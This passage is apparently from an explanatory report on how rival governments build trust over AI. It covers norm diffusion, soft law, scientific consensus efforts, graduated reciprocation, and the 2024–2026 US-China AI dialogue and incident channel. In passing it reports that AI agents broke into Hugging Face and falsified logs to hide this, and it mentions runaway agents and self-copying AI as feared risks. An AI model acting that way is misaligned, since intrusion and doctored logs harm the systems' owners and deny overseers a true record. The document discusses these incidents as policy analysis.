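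Principles can also help people put pressure on their own governments. Finnemore and Sikkink use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who campaign for a new standard, and observe that those in a minority at home often cite international norms to strengthen their case. A well-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted non-binding principles on human rights as part of a wider settlement in Europe. The next year, Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record violations.

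In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They said it had released a model without publishing enough about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter had no legal force, but without the commitments the signatories would have had a much weaker basis for their complaint.

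To hold a government to a shared principle, advocates need a press that will report what they say and a government that won't arrest them. The Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled most members of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which dissolved itself in 1982. The same AI principle is therefore likely to constrain the American or British government more than the Chinese government, and a government in an open society might reasonably hesitate to sign it.

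### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life cycle of a successful norm. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, usually working through an organisation that gives them a platform, persuade a first group of governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments do so, others quickly join in a cascade, even without pressure at home, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform or be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm without debating it, largely because of professional training and habit.

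Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster, with about 60 states supporting a ban by May 1997 and more than 120 signing a treaty by the end of the year. In both cases the turning point came when about a third of all states had joined, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes sooner. They acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will.

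Most norms about frontier AI are probably still emerging, judging by how much states have changed their conduct. Signatures on AI declarations are not enough to show that a norm cascade has begun, because a state may endorse a principle without changing anything it does. Adopting women's suffrage, by contrast, required a state to change its law.

It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and for frontier AI the United States and China are plainly critical. The land mine ban spread without either of them. Petrova, who compared it with the later ban on cluster munitions, argues that opposition from great powers can even help a norm take off when campaigners and leading governments push for it. But each country that cleared its minefields made its own people safer, whereas the danger from frontier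 AI would hardly change if a hundred countries renounced models they had no means of building.

Some AI norms are more likely to spread than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms spread best when they are clear and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has a short causal chain. A norm against using AI to make sexual images of children nearly fits this description, but a norm against training a model that might later escape human control does not, because the harm lies in the future and experts disagree about the steps leading to it.

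### Soft law as a first step

Governments have put most of their shared principles on AI into soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard account of why states choose it. In their scheme, an agreement can be hard or soft in three respects: how precise its rules are, how strongly it obliges the parties, and how far it lets a third party decide disputes. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses the same scheme. The OECD text defines an AI system fairly precisely, but it obliges the parties only weakly, and no outside body rules on disputes.

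Abbott and Snidal accept that hard law makes promises more credible, but they think soft law often suits states better. It is easier to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty, which matters when AI laboratories also do military work. It also helps states with different interests compromise and lets them learn. A government that does not know what AI will be able to do in five years has good reason to avoid binding itself to a rule that may prove wrong. The OECD, for example, was able to change its definition of an AI system about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

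Non-binding principles are less credible than binding commitments. Guzman (2003) treats formal treaties, monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement as ways for a state to make breaking its promise more damaging to itself, so that others will believe the promise. According to Shaffer and Pollack, he thinks states choose soft law (non-binding agreements) when they are uncertain about the future and want to limit the damage to their reputation if they later break their word. A partner will notice this, which is another reason why a signature on such an agreement is weak evidence of intent.

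Soft law can still prepare the way for hard law. Governments first agree on terms and gain some experience, and those that want more then draft a treaty using the same language. This can take decades. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two binding covenants based on it came into force only in 1976. The process has been faster for AI. In September 2024, five years after the OECD text, the Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature, using the OECD's definition. The convention is legally binding, but it excludes national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it may not cover the uses of AI that rivals fear most.

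A non-binding text can also hinder a binding one. Shaffer and Pollack find that hard and soft law tend to reinforce each other when powerful states agree. When they disagree about who should benefit, each state promotes rules in whichever forum suits it, sometimes to undermine existing rules elsewhere. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. There are signs of the same rivalry over AI. China has promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative since 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

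### Scientists who share beliefs

Negotiators can't settle how dangerous AI is, but scientists on both sides might narrow the disagreement. The political scientist Peter Haas uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom governments recognise as authorities and who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and the policies that follow. He developed the idea from the cleanup of the Mediterranean. Finnemore and Sikkink recount that ecologists there persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded people.

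Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in 1992. Around 1960 a group of American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, concluded that missile defences could make war more likely because they threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. Members of the group advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and their Soviet counterparts heard the argument at scientific meetings. When American leaders proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected them. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. A rival explanation is that these defences were expensive and did not work well, but the group's argument gave both governments a reason to see a limit as in their own interest.

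Scientists have tried to build something similar for AI. Governments at the 2023 summit in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and its advisory panel included members nominated by the United States and China. The authors agreed that capabilities were rising quickly and that some models could already assist in harmful acts. They reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, with views ranging from implausible to likely. They made no policy recommendations.

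The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, are smaller and more outspoken. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face two years later looks like the sort of event the second red line was meant to rule out, though whether the damage was serious enough is debatable.

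The Singapore Consensus involved more people and addressed less contentious topics. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) groups the research topics into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and leaves out policy. It also identifies areas of mutual interest, in which competitors lose little by sharing results, and compares these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

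Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the conclusions of the second meeting, held in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

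The change in Chinese contributors between the two lists matters for US-China cooperation. In 2025 the participants from Chinese organisations came from universities and research bodies. The 2026 list also included Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and a research institute under China's industry ministry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were on both lists. Neither list includes a US federal agency, although British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes took part in both years.

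Governments have been more willing to seek scientific advice on AI than to adopt it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Governments have taken up the red lines less. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul said they would work on thresholds for severe risks, but other experts were urging the same thing, and China did not sign their statement. The Singapore documents do not commit any government to anything. Song and colleagues note that the contributors spoke as individuals, and Bengio and colleagues describe the later document as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document.

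AI scientists agree on what to study but disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. That falls well short of what Adler's strategists achieved, since they shared a specific causal argument and took it into government. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, so better science may not be the main thing missing.

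### Do states keep their promises?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in 1993 that states generally mean to comply with the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once a treaty is in force, officials find it easier to follow it than to reopen every decision. The Chayeses attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take, and so considered clarification and practical help better remedies than punishment. Their argument applies to AI in one respect, since a government that means to comply may lack oversight of its own laboratories.

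George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may show only that the promises were shallow. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but usually also a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, the agreement held if states gave each round at least 1/3 of the weight of the one before. Suppose a deeper agreement raises the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5 and the reward for cheating from 5 to 8, while mutual racing still pays 2. A cheater now gains 3 once and loses 3 in every later round, so the required weight rises to 1/2. Governments with a weight of 0.4 would keep the shallow agreement but break the deeper one, so their compliance with the first would be poor evidence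 that they would comply with the second.

Researchers have tested whether promises change conduct by studying an International Monetary Fund rule under which members may promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made the promise were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries had differed from the others before they promised, and that most of the effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. Promises probably do change conduct, but by less than the raw compliance rate suggests.

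AI principles are very shallow promises. The OECD text requires almost nothing beyond what its supporters were already willing to do, and the Singapore scientists deliberately looked for areas where sharing requires little sacrifice. Chayes and Chayes may be right about the intentions of governments that comply with such texts, but we can learn little from their compliance about how they would treat a limit on their most capable models. A better test is whether a government has given up something it wanted in order to keep its word.

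### The use and danger of vague words

Vague principles may also hide disagreement. The AI principles that the G20 welcomed in 2019 include respect for democratic values, and China's leaders accepted them. Nobody took this to mean that China and the United States agreed about democracy. Vague wording on safety is more dangerous because the disagreement is harder to see. If one government takes "human control" to mean that a person approves each important action, and another takes it to mean that a person could switch the system off, the first may see the second's ordinary conduct as cheating. Trust would then fall even though both had kept their word as they understood it.

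Defenders of vague wording answer that the alternative is often no text. Governments that cannot agree on a rule can still commit to discussing it, and they can try to make the wording more precise at later meetings. The Helsinki Final Act worked partly because it provided for follow-up meetings, at which Western governments repeatedly raised the Soviet record on human rights.

This reply is convincing when a text provides for later review. The OECD's does, since its committee must report on the principles within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. But the last major revision was in May 2024, so the next report may not come until 2029, and frontier AI is changing much faster than that. Until governments settle what a principle requires, they have little way of telling whether a rival is complying with it, so they have little chance to earn each other's trust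 by complying.

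## How rivals build trust, and the US-China talks on AI

Governments that have not agreed on precise rules cannot earn trust by keeping them, so one of them has to make a different kind of first move. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a safe way to do this. He thought Cold War negotiations kept failing because each side wanted proof of good faith before giving anything up. Under his plan, which he called GRIT and others call graduated reciprocation, one side goes first but starts with concessions that would do it little harm if the other side did not reciprocate.

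### Osgood's plan

1. The state announces that it wants to reduce tension, describes a small concession and says when it will make it.
2. It makes the concession on time, even if the rival has promised nothing.
3. It invites the rival to respond but lets the rival choose how.
4. If the rival responds, the state makes a larger concession. If the rival does nothing, the state tries a few more small ones and then stops. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position.

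The announcement matters because a rival can explain away an unexpected concession as an accident or a way of saving money. Osgood let the rival choose how to respond because leaders who give in to a specific demand may look weak at home. He also wanted outsiders to be able to check each concession, and he ruled out any that would weaken the state's ability to retaliate.

For AI, Washington might announce that for six months it will tell Beijing within three days of learning that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network. If Beijing did something comparable, the next step could be to report serious failures inside laboratories. If Beijing only used the notices as propaganda, Washington could stop and would have lost little.

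### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days Soviet diplomats dropped their objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and the Americans stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said his country would stop producing strategic bombers.

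On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and thought they largely fitted Osgood's theory. Kennedy had announced a concession that other states could check and that did not weaken American forces, and the exchanges grew from gestures into a treaty. Etzioni also noted that some of the gestures involved little sacrifice, since the Soviet Union was probably going to phase out the bombers anyway.

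Another reading is that both governments' interests had changed before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and messages between them had taken hours to arrive. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and had economic reasons to spend less on arms. The dates support this reading. Soviet negotiators had agreed to a hotline in principle in April, and Kennedy announced in the speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to test ban talks in Moscow. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests, and the treaty let them keep testing underground.

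There is a similar dispute about Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s, which Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute largely to Soviet economic decline. The two explanations are partly compatible in both cases, because a government that has come to want an agreement still has to convince its rival, and gestures can help. Kennedy's speech probably sped up a settlement that both sides already had reasons to want, so it is weak evidence that small concessions can win over a rival that prefers to race.

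### Experiments and event data

Psychologists tested parts of Osgood's plan on students. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick (1968) devised a simplified arms race in which players could turn missiles into factories. Some students faced a programmed opponent that copied their moves, and others faced one that disarmed slightly further than they had. Students cooperated more with both programs than with each other, but the generous program had little advantage over the one that copied. Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins (1978) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a programmed opponent that also announced its intention to cooperate. Players cooperated more with it than with an opponent that silently copied their last move, so the announcement may have helped.

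Tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, works poorly when states misread each other. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 4 if both sides restrain themselves, 2 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Two states that play tit for tat and never make a mistake get 4 in every round. But if each occasionally misreads restraint as racing, or racing as restraint, one mistake starts a chain of retaliation that continues until another mistake interrupts it. In the long run, the states spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, and their average payoff is (4 + 2 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 2.75. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but do not change the long-run average.

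The usual remedy is to forgive some apparent cheating. If a state forgives with probability q, a rival that always races gets 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q per round. This is less than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint as long as q is below 2/3. Patient states could therefore overlook more than half of all apparent violations without making constant cheating profitable. They would do better still if they could tell accidents from cheating, which is a strong reason to have a channel for asking each other about apparent violations.

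The laboratory opponents were programs that always did what they announced, and the stakes were small. Event data, which come from news reports of what governments did to each other, are closer to real diplomacy. Researchers score each act from hostile to friendly and test whether one government's acts predict the other's response. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China in *Three-Way Street* (1990), with data from 1948 to 1989. They found that governments often reciprocated, but also tended strongly to go on treating each other as they had before. A long series of gestures therefore had a better chance of changing a relationship than a single one, whose effect was likely to fade.

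Pressure sometimes led to cooperation too. Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse (1997) found reciprocity in the Bosnian war, but also found that Serb forces cooperated more with the Bosnian government after outside powers had acted against the Serbs. Neither study can fully separate a response to a rival from a response to events that affected both sides. Together with the experiments, they suggest that reciprocity is common but requires repetition, and that rivals return hostility as readily as goodwill.

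### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure requires less of a rival than graduated reciprocation does, because neither side has to forgo building anything. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states in Europe gave each other 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A government that received notice did not need to wonder whether the troops were about to invade. Over time, as governments came to expect notice, an unannounced manoeuvre also became a stronger warning sign.

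The hotline was useful for a similar reason. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to help the ship. A government planning an attack would also claim to be on a rescue mission, so such a claim is more credible when the other side can check it. Soviet forces could do so by watching where the aircraft flew.

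The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They would do so over the existing hotline between the two governments.

A crisis line helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. American officials tend to think crisis lines are most needed when relations are bad, whereas Beijing has often treated contact as dependent on good relations.

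Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on rules for encounters between autonomous military systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement on naval incidents. Participants at a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley discussed other measures for AI: crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, publishing documents on how models work, marking AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests.

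Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and set up a technical working group that meets regularly. For emergencies, she thinks starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies is more practical than starting with a full crisis system. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

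Contact points would be easy to set up and useful even between governments that expect little of each other. A list of forbidden cyber activities would require more trust, because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot prove who was behind it.

### Research that rivals can share

Some cooperation on safety could help a rival build better models or learn secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compare four research areas by these risks, and by whether the work could advance dangerous AI everywhere or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage.

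| Area | Example of shared work | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | A partner uses them to improve its own models, or tampers with them |
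| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities can also improve it; tests of cyberattack skills may reveal secrets |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification research mostly develops ways to confirm claims developers have already made, which need not make any model more capable. Writing a protocol usually means putting existing knowledge into a standard form. A verification system could still contain a planted flaw, but they suggest that researchers could publish the design and pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

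Differences within an area can be as large as those between areas. A joint test of whether models produce biased text would reveal little, while a joint test of their ability to attack a power grid might require sharing details of the grid. Sharing can also benefit the side that gives. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. These early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

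These ratings come from reasoning and examples, since no one has measured how much rivals have leaked or gained through such projects. The paper also leaves the benefits of each area to later work, so the safest area may not be the most valuable. Still, its argument supports starting with an incident channel, because the two governments can agree on what counts as an incident without either showing the other a model.

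### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks dedicated to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Bucknall and colleagues write that they planned further rounds, but Xiao writes that more than two years then passed without an official dialogue on AI.

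Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further that November, when they met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. But the White House's summary covered only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack or plan a response. Neither country offered the other a way to check that it was complying. The statement was a real shift for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a document on military AI that contained a similar commitment, but it probably didn't require either government to change its plans.

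### The September 2026 agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue and had already exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits. Both men are their governments' lead trade negotiators.

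Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed when the visit ended. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
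| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The commitments are almost identical, but the terms differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants people to call the technology super intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. Beijing did not confirm this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry statement that China "respects the US side's wording", and China's own text kept "AI".

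For now this is mostly a matter of courtesy, because American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. But researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, and by that definition the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have caused an "SI incident". Any written procedure for the channel will need to define the term.

The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,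 governance* (2026) reports.

Bessent described a narrower agenda, saying that talks might cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Washington and Beijing can run an incident channel without settling this disagreement over regulation, but it is likely to return if the dialogue turns to rules for developers.

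The Washington visit also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may also matter for AI, since a military that detects an AI-driven attack would probably contact its counterpart before contacting trade negotiators.

### November and the Shenzhen meeting

In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Straits Times' preview of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, quotes him and describes the channel as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to bring closer to completion. Model testing falls in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rivals to share, but exchanging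 general practices would be safer than exchanging the tests themselves.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved whenever AI makes a military decision, and not to let it take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

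If both governments confirmed Bessent's version, it would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks contains no promise about the military, so Bessent's version is weak evidence of what either government will do. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

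It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The leaders discussed AI at their Shenzhen meeting with Bessent present, but press accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue that he and He Lifeng lead. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA reported on the meeting. China's Ministry of Commerce had set the end of November as the deadline, so a session could still have followed the summit.

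The incident channel was not yet operating. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. This is weaker than the September texts, in which both governments agreed to establish a channel. But two months is a short time to set one up. The American-Soviet hotline began operating in August 1963, more than four months after Moscow accepted the idea.

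### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would require a message. American specialists quoted by VOA suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo thinks a likely one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

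The Medicare breach shows why the choice of trigger matters. If an American agent had entered a Chinese health portal in the same way, Washington would have had to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's, since the known damage was small. Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports, and officials would take each one seriously. Triolo's would do more to build trust, because it would give the two governments regular practice and a record by which to judge each other. But it might also produce more reports than officials could read, unless the governments excluded trivial cases.

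Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. Even when reporting an accident, a government could mislead its rival by passing on a company's false records in good faith. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The two sides would need to agree on what evidence should accompany a warning.

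They also have not announced who would answer. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach the two leaders. These suggestions are compatible, since technical staff could handle ordinary cases and pass the worst on to the leaders. Triolo adds that the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A company that has to describe a failure to a foreign government will want to know who may read the report and whether anyone can use it to attack its systems.

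Success in the short term could be modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements that reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute. A simple drill in which each side sends a message and the other answers within an hour would test the communication channel better than another summit statement.

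### The chip rule

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. It already restricted sales to China and also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in data centres elsewhere. CNA reports that exporters now need licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had already said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

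Xiao had warned against such timing in September. She argued that progress in official talks requires some mutual confidence, and asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also listed other sources of suspicion, including Chinese claims of a backdoor in the American model Claude, American claims that Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models, and rival institutions such as China's new world AI organisation and the US-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica. She thought such reciprocal actions could undermine the dialogue before it achieved anything.

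The United States defends its chip controls by arguing that advanced chips could strengthen China's military and AI industry, whatever the two sides agree about safety. Chan told the AFP news agency that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If Chan is right, controls that protect the lead may make cooperation easier for Washington, although they make it harder for Beijing.

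Trust here concerns a particular agreement, and the chip rule broke no promise about AI safety. Beijing can believe that Washington wants to keep China behind and still trust it to report a runaway agent. The rule does more damage if Beijing concludes that the safety talks are also meant to keep China behind. Beijing would be most suspicious of limits on capabilities, which might preserve the American lead, and much less suspicious of warnings about accidents.

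Talks between rivals have sometimes survived disputes over other issues and sometimes not. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later Moscow still received President Richard Nixon and signed agreements on nuclear arms and naval incidents. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Soviet leaders badly wanted an agreement that was nearly finished, whereas the talks China suspended had produced little and so were easy to give up.

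Beijing's first response was mild. China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, and Xi said the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China has good reason to protect its relationship with Trump because it wants to stop further controls. This suggests Beijing had not given up on the talks, but a government may also stay polite while preparing to retaliate.

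Analysts disagreed about the effect on AI safety. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably narrowed. She cited a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and divisions in Washington that left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. Nicholas Cook, a Hong Kong lawyer who works on AI, told AFP before the summit that the Nvidia affair, if anything, strengthened the case for dialogue. The divisions in Washington may be more damaging to trust than the chip scandal, because a government that cannot control its own agencies may break a promise it meant to keep.

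Trump had postponed even tougher chip limits, according to American press reports, and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Osgood would have seen this as a wasted opportunity, because Washington did not present the delay as a concession or invite a response, and it issued the narrower rule in the same week. Beijing could reasonably attribute the delay to politeness or to a dispute within the administration.

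The dialogue is more vulnerable because the governments have made it part of their trade consultations. The officials who would discuss a runaway AI agent are also negotiating tariffs, and Bessent's department helped draft the chip curbs. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior attention it might not get elsewhere, but the dialogue could suffer if the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 without a replacement. CNA reports that when Washington extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides later shelved their measures. An incident channel run by technical staff outside the trade talks would be more likely to survive another such dispute.

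## What nuclear governance shows

People who want international controls on dangerous AI often look to nuclear technology for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. But "nuclear governance" covers three systems, and each depends on trust in a different way.

| System | Main promise | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them | International inspectors |
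| Arms control | Rivals will limit or destroy their own weapons | Each other's inspectors and satellites |
| Reactor safety | Governments and operators will run power plants safely | Other governments and operators |

### The non-proliferation bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every state belongs, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

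A state that gives up nuclear weapons takes a risk if its neighbours might be building them secretly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, reduces this risk through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections designed to detect anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also commits its five nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament, but nobody inspects their progress. The other members have to trust them to keep this commitment, and many say the five have not kept it.

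For each plant, inspectors take the opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. Any nonzero result is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

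The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. The IAEA therefore aims to check separated plutonium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year. Quick detection makes cheating less attractive, as in the repeated game above, but a monthly check could come too late for plutonium metal.

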